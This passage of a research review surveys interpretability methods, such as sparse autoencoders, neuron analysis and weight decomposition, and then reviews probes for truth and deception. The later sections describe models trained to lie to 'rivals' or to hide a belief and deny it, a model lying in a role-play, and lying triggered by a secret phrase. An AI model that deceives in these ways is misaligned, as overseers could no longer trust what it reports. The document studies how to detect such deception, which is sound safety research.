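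They also tested five relations that have no fixed wording, including causal explanation, planning and backtracking (revising a choice after an obstacle). For each relation, they chose one feature from each SAE and set a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They then tested the features on passages that another language model had rewritten to keep the relation but remove the usual words for it. The feature from the SAE trained on chunk averages detected backtracking in 66% of these passages, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%.

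The comparison puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. The rewritten passages had to avoid the words that most activated those SAEs' features, and control passages without the relation had to include them. Each SAE could also use only one feature per relation, so a concept split among several features would look like a failure. Even so, 66% is good evidence that an unsupervised search can find a relation that doesn't depend on particular words.

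### Features that stay active through a passage

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) had already proposed another solution in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the subject of a text changes slowly, while its grammar changes from word to word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should be active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should be active only on words such as "plants".

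They reserved 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. These features have to reconstruct as much of each activation as they can by themselves, and the other 80% fill in the rest. An additional term in the training objective encourages the high-level features to be similar at adjacent tokens. For each token in a batch, this term includes

−ln( exp(s) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

where s is the cosine similarity between the token's high-level features and those of the token just before it, and the sum runs over the preceding tokens of every passage in the batch, including its own. With two passages, similarities of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other give 0.37. If both similarities are 0.5, the result is 0.69, which is worse. Without the comparison between passages, the SAE could satisfy the objective by keeping the same features active all the time.

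The team trained these SAEs on two small language models. When they joined extracts from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active features changed where the subject changed, while those of an earlier SAE design varied almost from token to token. Probes using the new features also identified the subject of a question more accurately, with little or no loss of accuracy in identifying parts of speech.

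But in the later census by Wang and colleagues, only 16.8% of a temporal SAE's features were high-level, no larger a share than in the standard SAE. This may be partly because the extra objective applies to only a fifth of the dictionary. They also used a different model and trained the temporal SAE themselves, so the result may not hold for the original temporal SAEs.

Staying active for a whole passage is also a poor test of whether a feature is abstract, because medical vocabulary can persist for pages and a betrayal may take one sentence. If the betrayal has strength 3 on 4 tokens of a 128-token chunk, its average strength over the chunk is 12/128, or about 0.09. Both methods therefore favour topics and styles over brief events, and they seem particularly unsuited to a relation such as "next", which links different items at each step. The success with backtracking came from passages of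 about 300 words written so that the relation extended over several chunks.

### Whether general features sit above specific ones

A concept can also be abstract because it covers many others, as "sport" covers "tennis". In principle, a search could recover the whole hierarchy, but absorption makes this harder because a specific feature can stop the general one from being active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) tested six types of SAE on networks that process images. For most types, it linked two features as parent and child if the parent was usually active when the child was. It treated a feature as more abstract if the images that activated it were less alike, so its results are about generality, not about concepts that people can't see.

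A standard SAE on the image network CLIP produced a hierarchy of about 2,100 features, roughly a third of its dictionary, and the parents were usually more general than their children. But only about 80 features were at the third level or deeper. A design that learns to reconstruct an image with several different limits on the number of active features had the most at those levels, about 1,150. Another design imposed a hierarchy during training. Its parents and children were active together as intended, but the children were generally no more specific than the parents.

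Even when a parent and child were both active, in many cases a stronger child went with a weaker parent, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The feature for tennis should instead become stronger, or at least stay the same, as the evidence for a tennis racket increases. Because of soft absorption, a researcher who looked only at a general feature's most active images would tend to miss the clearest specific cases.

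In the deepest hierarchy, a feature for birds covered chickens, which divided further into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also covered angels, presumably because they have wings. Another feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These scenes look nothing alike, but CLIP learned from captions, and "pool" can mean a swimming pool or billiards. A feature can therefore look very general because it follows a surface cue, such as a shared word.

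### Features best described by what they do

Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it most works if those texts share a subject or a word. But a feature might help a model copy whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current phrase. The texts that activate it most might then include a recipe, a contract and a list of random words, which share only repetition. A person or language model looking for a shared topic would either find none or invent one. Even a label that describes the texts correctly may leave out how the feature affects the model's next word.

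*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features of this kind in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Using terms borrowed from programming, the paper calls a feature value-like if it corresponds to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, and pointer-like if it corresponds to an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying.

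The researchers looked for pointer-like features using four tasks, including copying from random sequences, translating words after a few examples, and completing invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and checked that these features were active across the task's variants. In one of the SAEs, only nine features met this standard for a task of matching random words to labels. Removing all nine reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly reduced it only to 93.6% on average. Four of the five features for copying were also among the nine, which suggests that the two tasks share an operation.

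Hoang and colleagues then measured what each feature does to the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, from which it calculates probabilities. The effect of removing a feature in context c is

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with it

If the feature always affects the output in the same way, removing it changes the logits in the same direction in different contexts. But if it helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, removing it lowers a different logit each time. The two effects could be (−2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0), for example, which have a cosine similarity of 0.

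The table combines the three SAEs in the study and leaves out features with too little data. The researchers selected some pointer-like features for more than one task and counted them once for each task.

| Effect on the output | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like (10,632) |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| A few shared dimensions | 1.3% | 19.1% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.4% |
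| No defined pattern | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Other patterns | 0% | 0.2% |

Hardly any features of either kind had one consistent effect, and the pointer-like ones rarely showed any simple pattern. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a fixed steering vector may not be enough to control operations such as copying. That doesn't quite follow, because they measured only effects on the final output, and a direction can start the same computation each time but lead to different outputs. For example, the function vector for "opposite" makes "cold" more likely after "hot" and "small" more likely after "big". Its effects on the output would also be scattered, but adding that one fixed vector works well.

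The study is some of the best evidence that SAE dictionaries contain features for relations and operations. But the researchers found these features by designing tasks that required the operations and checking which features were active, not by reading a list of labels. A feature that is active on nearly every prompt for a task could also reflect the prompt's layout. The removal tests make this less likely for the groups as a whole, but they don't establish what each feature does.

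### What a random network looks like to an SAE

A sensible label doesn't prove that the network learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a good test of features should distinguish it from a trained one.

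The researchers scored features with a common automated method. One language model reads a feature's most active texts and writes an explanation. A language model then receives the explanation and texts with certain tokens marked, and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. On this test, features from trained and random networks often had similar scores, especially in the larger models. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar. When the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time it occurred, the explanations did about as well as guessing, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

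The similarity is not very surprising, because a random network still produces related activations each time the same word appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The explanation "This feature is active on the word *Tuesday*" is accurate and earns a high score, even if the network represents nothing about what the word means.

To look for a difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

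H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained networks, the entropy rose from earlier to later layers. In random networks, it was generally lower and showed no such increase. That is what one would expect if training produced more abstract features and the usual scores failed to notice them. Entropy isn't a measure of abstractness by itself, however, because it was also high in the noise condition, where the features meant nothing. A feature also needs an accurate explanation, which is why the two measures are more useful together.

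Other tests have raised similar doubts. In their review, Hoang and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of an SAE at random values and found that it performed about as well as a fully trained one at causal editing and some kinds of probing. Steering with SAE features has also been unreliable. The review cites evidence that its effects vary with the wording of the prompt and can be the opposite of what the label implies, and that simpler methods often work better. Steering appears to improve when researchers choose features by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them.

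Wang and colleagues got better steering results from features trained on chunks. They tried several strengths for each feature and kept the one that scored best, to estimate what steering could achieve. Steering with a strength chosen in advance would probably work less well.

A common reply to such results is that people have used SAEs for the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, not to detecting known ones. Researchers may use an SAE to find a hypothesis that nobody would have thought of, then test it with other methods.

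This reply answers the complaint that SAEs are poor detectors, but only part of the complaint about random networks. A discovery method has to produce hypotheses worth testing, and a high explanation score doesn't distinguish a learned concept from a word the network merely passes along. It would help to run the same search on a random version of the network and give less weight to the kinds of feature that appear in both. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of coverage, since a model may represent injustice even if the search finds no feature for it.

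### The return to neurons

An SAE puts a second network, with its own biases, between the researcher and the model. Reading the model's own neurons avoids this, but in 2023 Anthropic argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding and recommended learned features instead. In that work, a rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron of a small language model.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. These neurons are the hidden units of the blocks that process each token position separately. Each neuron's activation is a single number, and Cammarata counts its positive and negative sides as separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4%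 were not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks that many apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", and during training it came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call the combination arbitrary. The example also shows how much the 90% figure depends on judgement, since a generous enough observer could relate almost any two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing.

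A companion study by Goodfire gives more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6 35B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

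AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes this fairly easy for a neuron with a distinctive topic, such as Colorado, because the model can rule out most of them at once. A stricter test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron, counting only damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is hard to do with a vague description.

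*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had questioned the move away from neurons before Tigges and colleagues did. It found that neurons were as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs, and used neurons to trace the causes of a model's outputs.

But a small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE used fewer than 300 features per token, although it covered only one layer and reconstructed it less accurately. Even if every neuron has a clear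 description, a person can't read thousands of descriptions for each token. The post doesn't test whether Cammarata's descriptions are right.

### Reading a neuron by its output

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model, instead of only what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they use the fact that a neuron always adds the same vector w to the model's running activation, multiplied by its own activation a:

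contribution = a × w

They read w with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in text and uses the result to translate a direction inside the model into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and that a newer version of the lens reduces the problem.

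One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has a simple effect on the output that reading its most active texts didn't reveal. It helps the model produce "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions have little else in common, and the automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, so the share of neurons with unrelated roles may be higher than 1%. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons tended to represent concepts related to the fact.

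In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. These results are promising because harmfulness is an abstract property with no fixed wording. However, a group of neurons for weapons, threats and drugs could detect much harmful text even if none of them represented harm.

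The best-known examples are fairly concrete or close to particular words, such as Donald Trump, the *Titanic*, Colorado, "do it yourself" and "John". None of these studies breaks down its neurons by concreteness, so it is unclear whether such neurons are more common or researchers just chose them as examples. There is no obvious reason why a neuron couldn't represent an abstract concept such as justice.

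Relations may be harder to find, because much of the evidence for them in language models comes from attention heads, whereas the neurons in these studies work on one position at a time. A neuron can respond to a relation once an attention head has brought the necessary information together, but a catalogue of neurons would not show how the head did that. The J-lens is also limited because it interprets a direction by the words that direction makes more likely. This works very well for the "John" neuron, but it would probably reveal little about the tags that connect a person with a country, since those tags don't stand for any word.

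General concepts may also lose their dedicated neurons as networks grow. Cammarata trained versions of an image network that differed 300-fold in size. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version might have separate neurons for specific kinds. Each neuron was easy to interpret, but the general concept could be spread over many of them. Larger SAEs can split general features similarly, so some of that splitting may come from the network as well as the SAE's objective.

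Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on listing every part of a model, whether neurons or features. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main goal had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more priority to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular cases of bad behaviour.

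### Decomposing the weights

SAE features and neuron activations show only what is active on a particular input, not the dispositional knowledge in a model's weights. Some researchers therefore try to divide the weights into parts that each carry out one mechanism.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the first of these methods in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They look for components that add up to the network's weights. As few components as possible should be needed to produce the network's output on any one input. Each component should also be simple, which roughly means that it reads and writes few directions.

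The second property does much of the work, because there are many ways to divide the same weights. Take a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged, so that its weight matrix is

W = [1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. One way to divide it is into [1 0; 0 0], which passes on the first number, and [0 0; 0 1], which passes on the second. Another is into [½ ½; ½ ½] and [½ −½; −½ ½]. Both pairs add up to W, and all four components are equally simple. But if the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first pair needs only one component at a time, while the second always needs both. For the input (1, 0), for instance, the second pair gives (½, ½) and (½, −½), and only their sum is right. The method would therefore prefer the first pair. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), it would prefer the second.

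This method was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a more practical version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. For each input, a small learned function gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, the component is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays intact, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between intact and absent. The network has to keep giving the same output whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importances low. A component can therefore have low importance only if the network really doesn't need it on that input.

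The original tests used tiny networks with known mechanisms. Braun and colleagues recovered five features that a network had stored in two dimensions, separated calculations that shared neurons, and found mechanisms that spanned multiple layers. The multi-layer mechanisms would be hard to find with an SAE trained on a single layer. The newer method recovered the mechanisms more accurately and worked on slightly larger networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended it to language models. The paper recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy model that performs a relational operation, continuing repeated sequences. It also found components for golf and basketball in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

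These results are encouraging about relations but provide little evidence yet about concepts such as justice or deception, because golf and basketball are concrete and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. A component's label also may not describe everything the component does, for the same reasons as with SAE features.

Working with weights also doesn't remove the need for suitable inputs. The method learns how to divide the weights by testing which parts the network needs on its training texts. If a model lies only when it sees a secret phrase, and the phrase never occurs in those texts, the tests give no basis for putting the lying mechanism in its own component. Its weights would still be somewhere among the components, because the components must add up to the whole network. They might end up in components that seem to do nothing, which researchers could investigate, whereas an SAE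 would give them no activation to notice.

Weight decomposition could also help find tacit knowledge, much as decomposing a pocket calculator's wiring might isolate the circuit that adds. Tacit goals are harder to find this way. If several separate mechanisms together make a chess program bring its queen out early, a perfect decomposition would list the mechanisms, but someone would still have to work out their combined effect.

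## Probes for truth and deception

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, but the concept doesn't need its own neuron, dictionary entry or component. Researchers have trained many probes to detect truth and deception, which are hard tests because neither has any characteristic wording. "The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam" is true and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" is false, but no word in either sentence is a sign of truth or falsehood. A set of examples may still contain surface cues that match the labels, so high accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth or deception.

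### Control tasks, transfer and causal tests

A probe may learn the labels by itself and use the activations only to recognise the input. For instance, it could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the network represents about grammar, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. The researcher gives every word a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The network has no reason to represent random labels, so a probe that learns them must be doing the work itself. The result is a measure called selectivity:

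selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

Low selectivity can be misleading. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe. It could do this because each word always had the same random label, and activations usually identify the word. High selectivity can also mislead, because networks encode surface cues too. A truth probe that only detected the word "not" could be highly selective, yet Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes the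 property being probed.

Researchers can instead design the random labels to test whether a probe relies on a cue they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, so they detected more than position. A similar control for truth probes would shuffle the labels among statements about the same city.

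Transfer is usually a harder test. A probe that detects truth should work on topics and sentence structures absent from its training data. Even if it does, the network might not use the direction the probe found, so researchers also move activations along that direction and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Early evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested transfer and causal effects in three Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Their test statements were simple ones about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. To find where the models might represent truth, they took the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and patched in activations from the same statement about Toronto. Patches at the end of the statement made the model more likely to label it true, so Marks and Tegmark trained their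 probes on activations from that position.

In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words, but only if the training set included both "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 13B model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" was roughly the opposite of the one for "smaller than", while in the 70B model the two agreed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that less capable models may represent something narrower than truth, such as close association. Because Beijing and China are closely associated, a probe that detected association would correctly label "Beijing is in China" as true, but would also label "Beijing is not in China" as true. Training on statements and their opposites discourages a probe from using this cue.

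A probe could also detect likely text rather than true text. In the statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability the 70B model assigned to the text was 0.95. Adding "not" changed the correlation to −0.89, because models assign high probability to familiar word pairs even after "not". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these datasets, so the truth probes must have detected something other than likelihood.

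For the causal test, the researchers asked the models to label statements TRUE or FALSE and steered them along each probe's direction. If D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect of steering on false statements is

(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A score of 1 means that the steered model treats false statements exactly like true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises the former to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. The 13B model scored 0.85 on this measure when the data were statements about cities and their negations, and the direction ran from the average false statement to the average true one. Logistic regression on the same data gave a direction that scored only 0.33, although the two methods produced similarly accurate probes. A probe's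 accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

A direction for likely text complicates the causal evidence, because it scored 0.70 in the same test despite being a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability were closely correlated in the Spanish statements. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

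*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why such a direction might exist. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that recognises whether one sentence is true can better predict the next. The paper's toy network learned individual facts first and developed a linear separation of true from false statements much later.

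### Looking for knowledge without labels

People may not know the right labels for everything a model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels with a method called contrast-consistent search. They paired each question with the answers "Yes" and "No", recorded the activations for both versions, and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ and p⁻, training makes the following small:

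(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second term discourages the probe from giving both answers 50%.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can meet these conditions just as well as knowledge. For example, a probe could assign probability 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if the question mentions a river, and the reverse otherwise. These probabilities would give zero loss, but they wouldn't depend on which answer is correct.

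A linear probe could use this rule only if the activations already contained the combination of "mentions a river" and "the answer is Yes", so the proof doesn't show that the method will fail in practice. But Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which this method and other unsupervised methods found a different prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the wording "Yes" or "No", and implicitly assumes that knowledge is the next most prominent, which isn't guaranteed.

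### What happens when statements change form

Researchers have mostly reported the results of recent tests as AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty" direction in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions. Swapping individual words lowered the AUC about as much as translating a question into another language and back, so the drop may be due to the new questions as much as to the new wording. Either cause would mean that the direction was not a general one for honesty.

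Some changes of format do less damage. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes trained on plain statements to statements in a chat. The AUC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, compared with an expected maximum of about 0.98 for a probe trained on the chat format. In the same paper, a direction for what people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is some evidence that truth probes don't just detect common beliefs, though according to the paper they may still track how coherent or likely a statement is.

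When a probe fails on reworded statements, it might have learned the wrong direction, or the network might represent the truth of those statements less clearly. To separate these explanations, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on each altered version of the statements in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead of reusing the old ones. The alterations included typos, Yoda-style word order, and translation into French and Spanish. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple facts before alteration, and became less accurate as the model assigned the text lower probability. Translation reduced accuracy more than the drop in probability would predict. Negation had almost no effect on the nonlinear probe.

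The decline was just as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. It was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. This is in some tension with Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth probes transfer better in larger models. Some decline is reasonable, because heavy typos and faulty translations can make a statement harder to understand. But the results suggest that a model can have a clear truth direction for ordinary statements and a much weaker one for the same facts in an unusual form.

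### Truth and the expected answer

The most serious mistake a lie detector can make is to confuse what is true with what the model is supposed to say. In honest conversations, the two are the same. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

If a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, the labels are the same as they would be for a probe of the expected answer, so nothing in the training data determines which of the two the probe detects. In conversations with rivals, the two sets of labels are opposite, so a probe with an AUC of 0.1 for truth would have an AUC of 0.9 for the expected answer.

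Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for truth on the rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

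Like the colour of a disc in Othello, the bit is a product of two variables, in this case the expected answer and the listener. A linear probe couldn't have computed it from those two alone, so the activations must also have contained the truth itself in linearly readable form. But the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of it. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples as the other one.

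In a related experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B several versions of instructions to answer allies honestly and deceive rivals. For one version, a probe trained on its ally trials scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe trained with a different version scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, so a truth probe that is accurate on honest answers may still fail when the model lies.

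### A probe for deception

A deception probe should be able to detect a model's dishonesty even if the person training the probe doesn't know which statements are false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced an influential example in 2025, which Cooney, Africa and Irving re-implemented and described in *Did you lie?* (2026). The researcher gives a model instructions that encourage either honesty or deception, followed by a factual statement without its last five words. The researcher then trains a linear probe on the activations at the last five tokens to distinguish the two kinds of instruction. Cutting the statement short presumably stops the probe from just learning whether the text is true.

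The researcher judges a new reply by averaging the probe's score over the reply's tokens and comparing the average with a threshold. The original study reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, which gave long replies more influence, instead of from each reply's average score. Correcting this lowered detection on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

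Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when deception is rare. If ten of 1,000 replies were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about ten honest ones.

Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best universal probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they chose those probes after seeing the results. Still, it fits the possibility that each instance of deception has a pattern but no single direction covers them all. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular subjects.

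### Deciding what counts as deception

Someone has to decide which replies are deceptive before a deception probe can be trained or tested. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this decision requires a view about what the model believes and intends. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Smith has also criticised the strong feature hypothesis.

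Much deceptive behaviour isn't strategic. A stick insect deceives predators with its shape, and an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner thinks. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex. A probe that detects this reflex perfectly might miss a model that plans to mislead someone.

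Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, which counts as a lie in the test, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It may have had no more intention to deceive than an actor has. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

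Instructions may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest. By contrast, simply asking a model to stop role-playing almost always ended the secret-agent kind of performance.

Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In conversation, a model also mostly produces text, so there may be no separate action that contradicts that text.

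Researchers can simplify the problem by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, but they still need to know what it believes. They can also use only cases where the model's written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive. But a probe tested only on these cases might be detecting the written plan, and could fail on a model that deceives without writing one.

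Finally, even with perfect labels, there may be nothing for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues point out that deception could be tacit, like the habits of a chess program that chooses each move by a separate search. They don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but they expect simple, reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms by default.

### Models trained to keep a secret

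Cooney and colleagues tried to build cases where the model's belief was clearer. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, to mention it in their written reasoning, and to deny it in their replies. One model believed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine "allée", but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. The belief also affected some tasks unlike those in training, which makes it less likely that the model had learned only a reflex.

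The researchers tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe and two other detectors on these models. One, their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, reads the activation when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The other, an older method, asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for unusual answers. The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

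| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. The probes still carried some information about lying. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.75, so part of its problem was that a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer suited these models. It also did poorly when the researchers used instructions instead of training to produce the models with beliefs about gender, so training alone can't explain its failure.

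According to Cooney and colleagues, an earlier collection of tests called Liars' Bench also found near-chance accuracy in many settings, but some of its labels were doubtful. In one part, a language model used as a checker disagreed with the supposed right answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Requiring better labels limits which lies the tests can include. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can already detect in some other way.

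A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results on the same kind of trained model. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Most of the labels came from contradictions within a conversation. For example, a model might give a wrong answer and then say "Yes" when asked if it had been accurate. Their most powerful probe was a small transformer that read many tokens at six layers, whereas Cooney and colleagues' probes read one layer.

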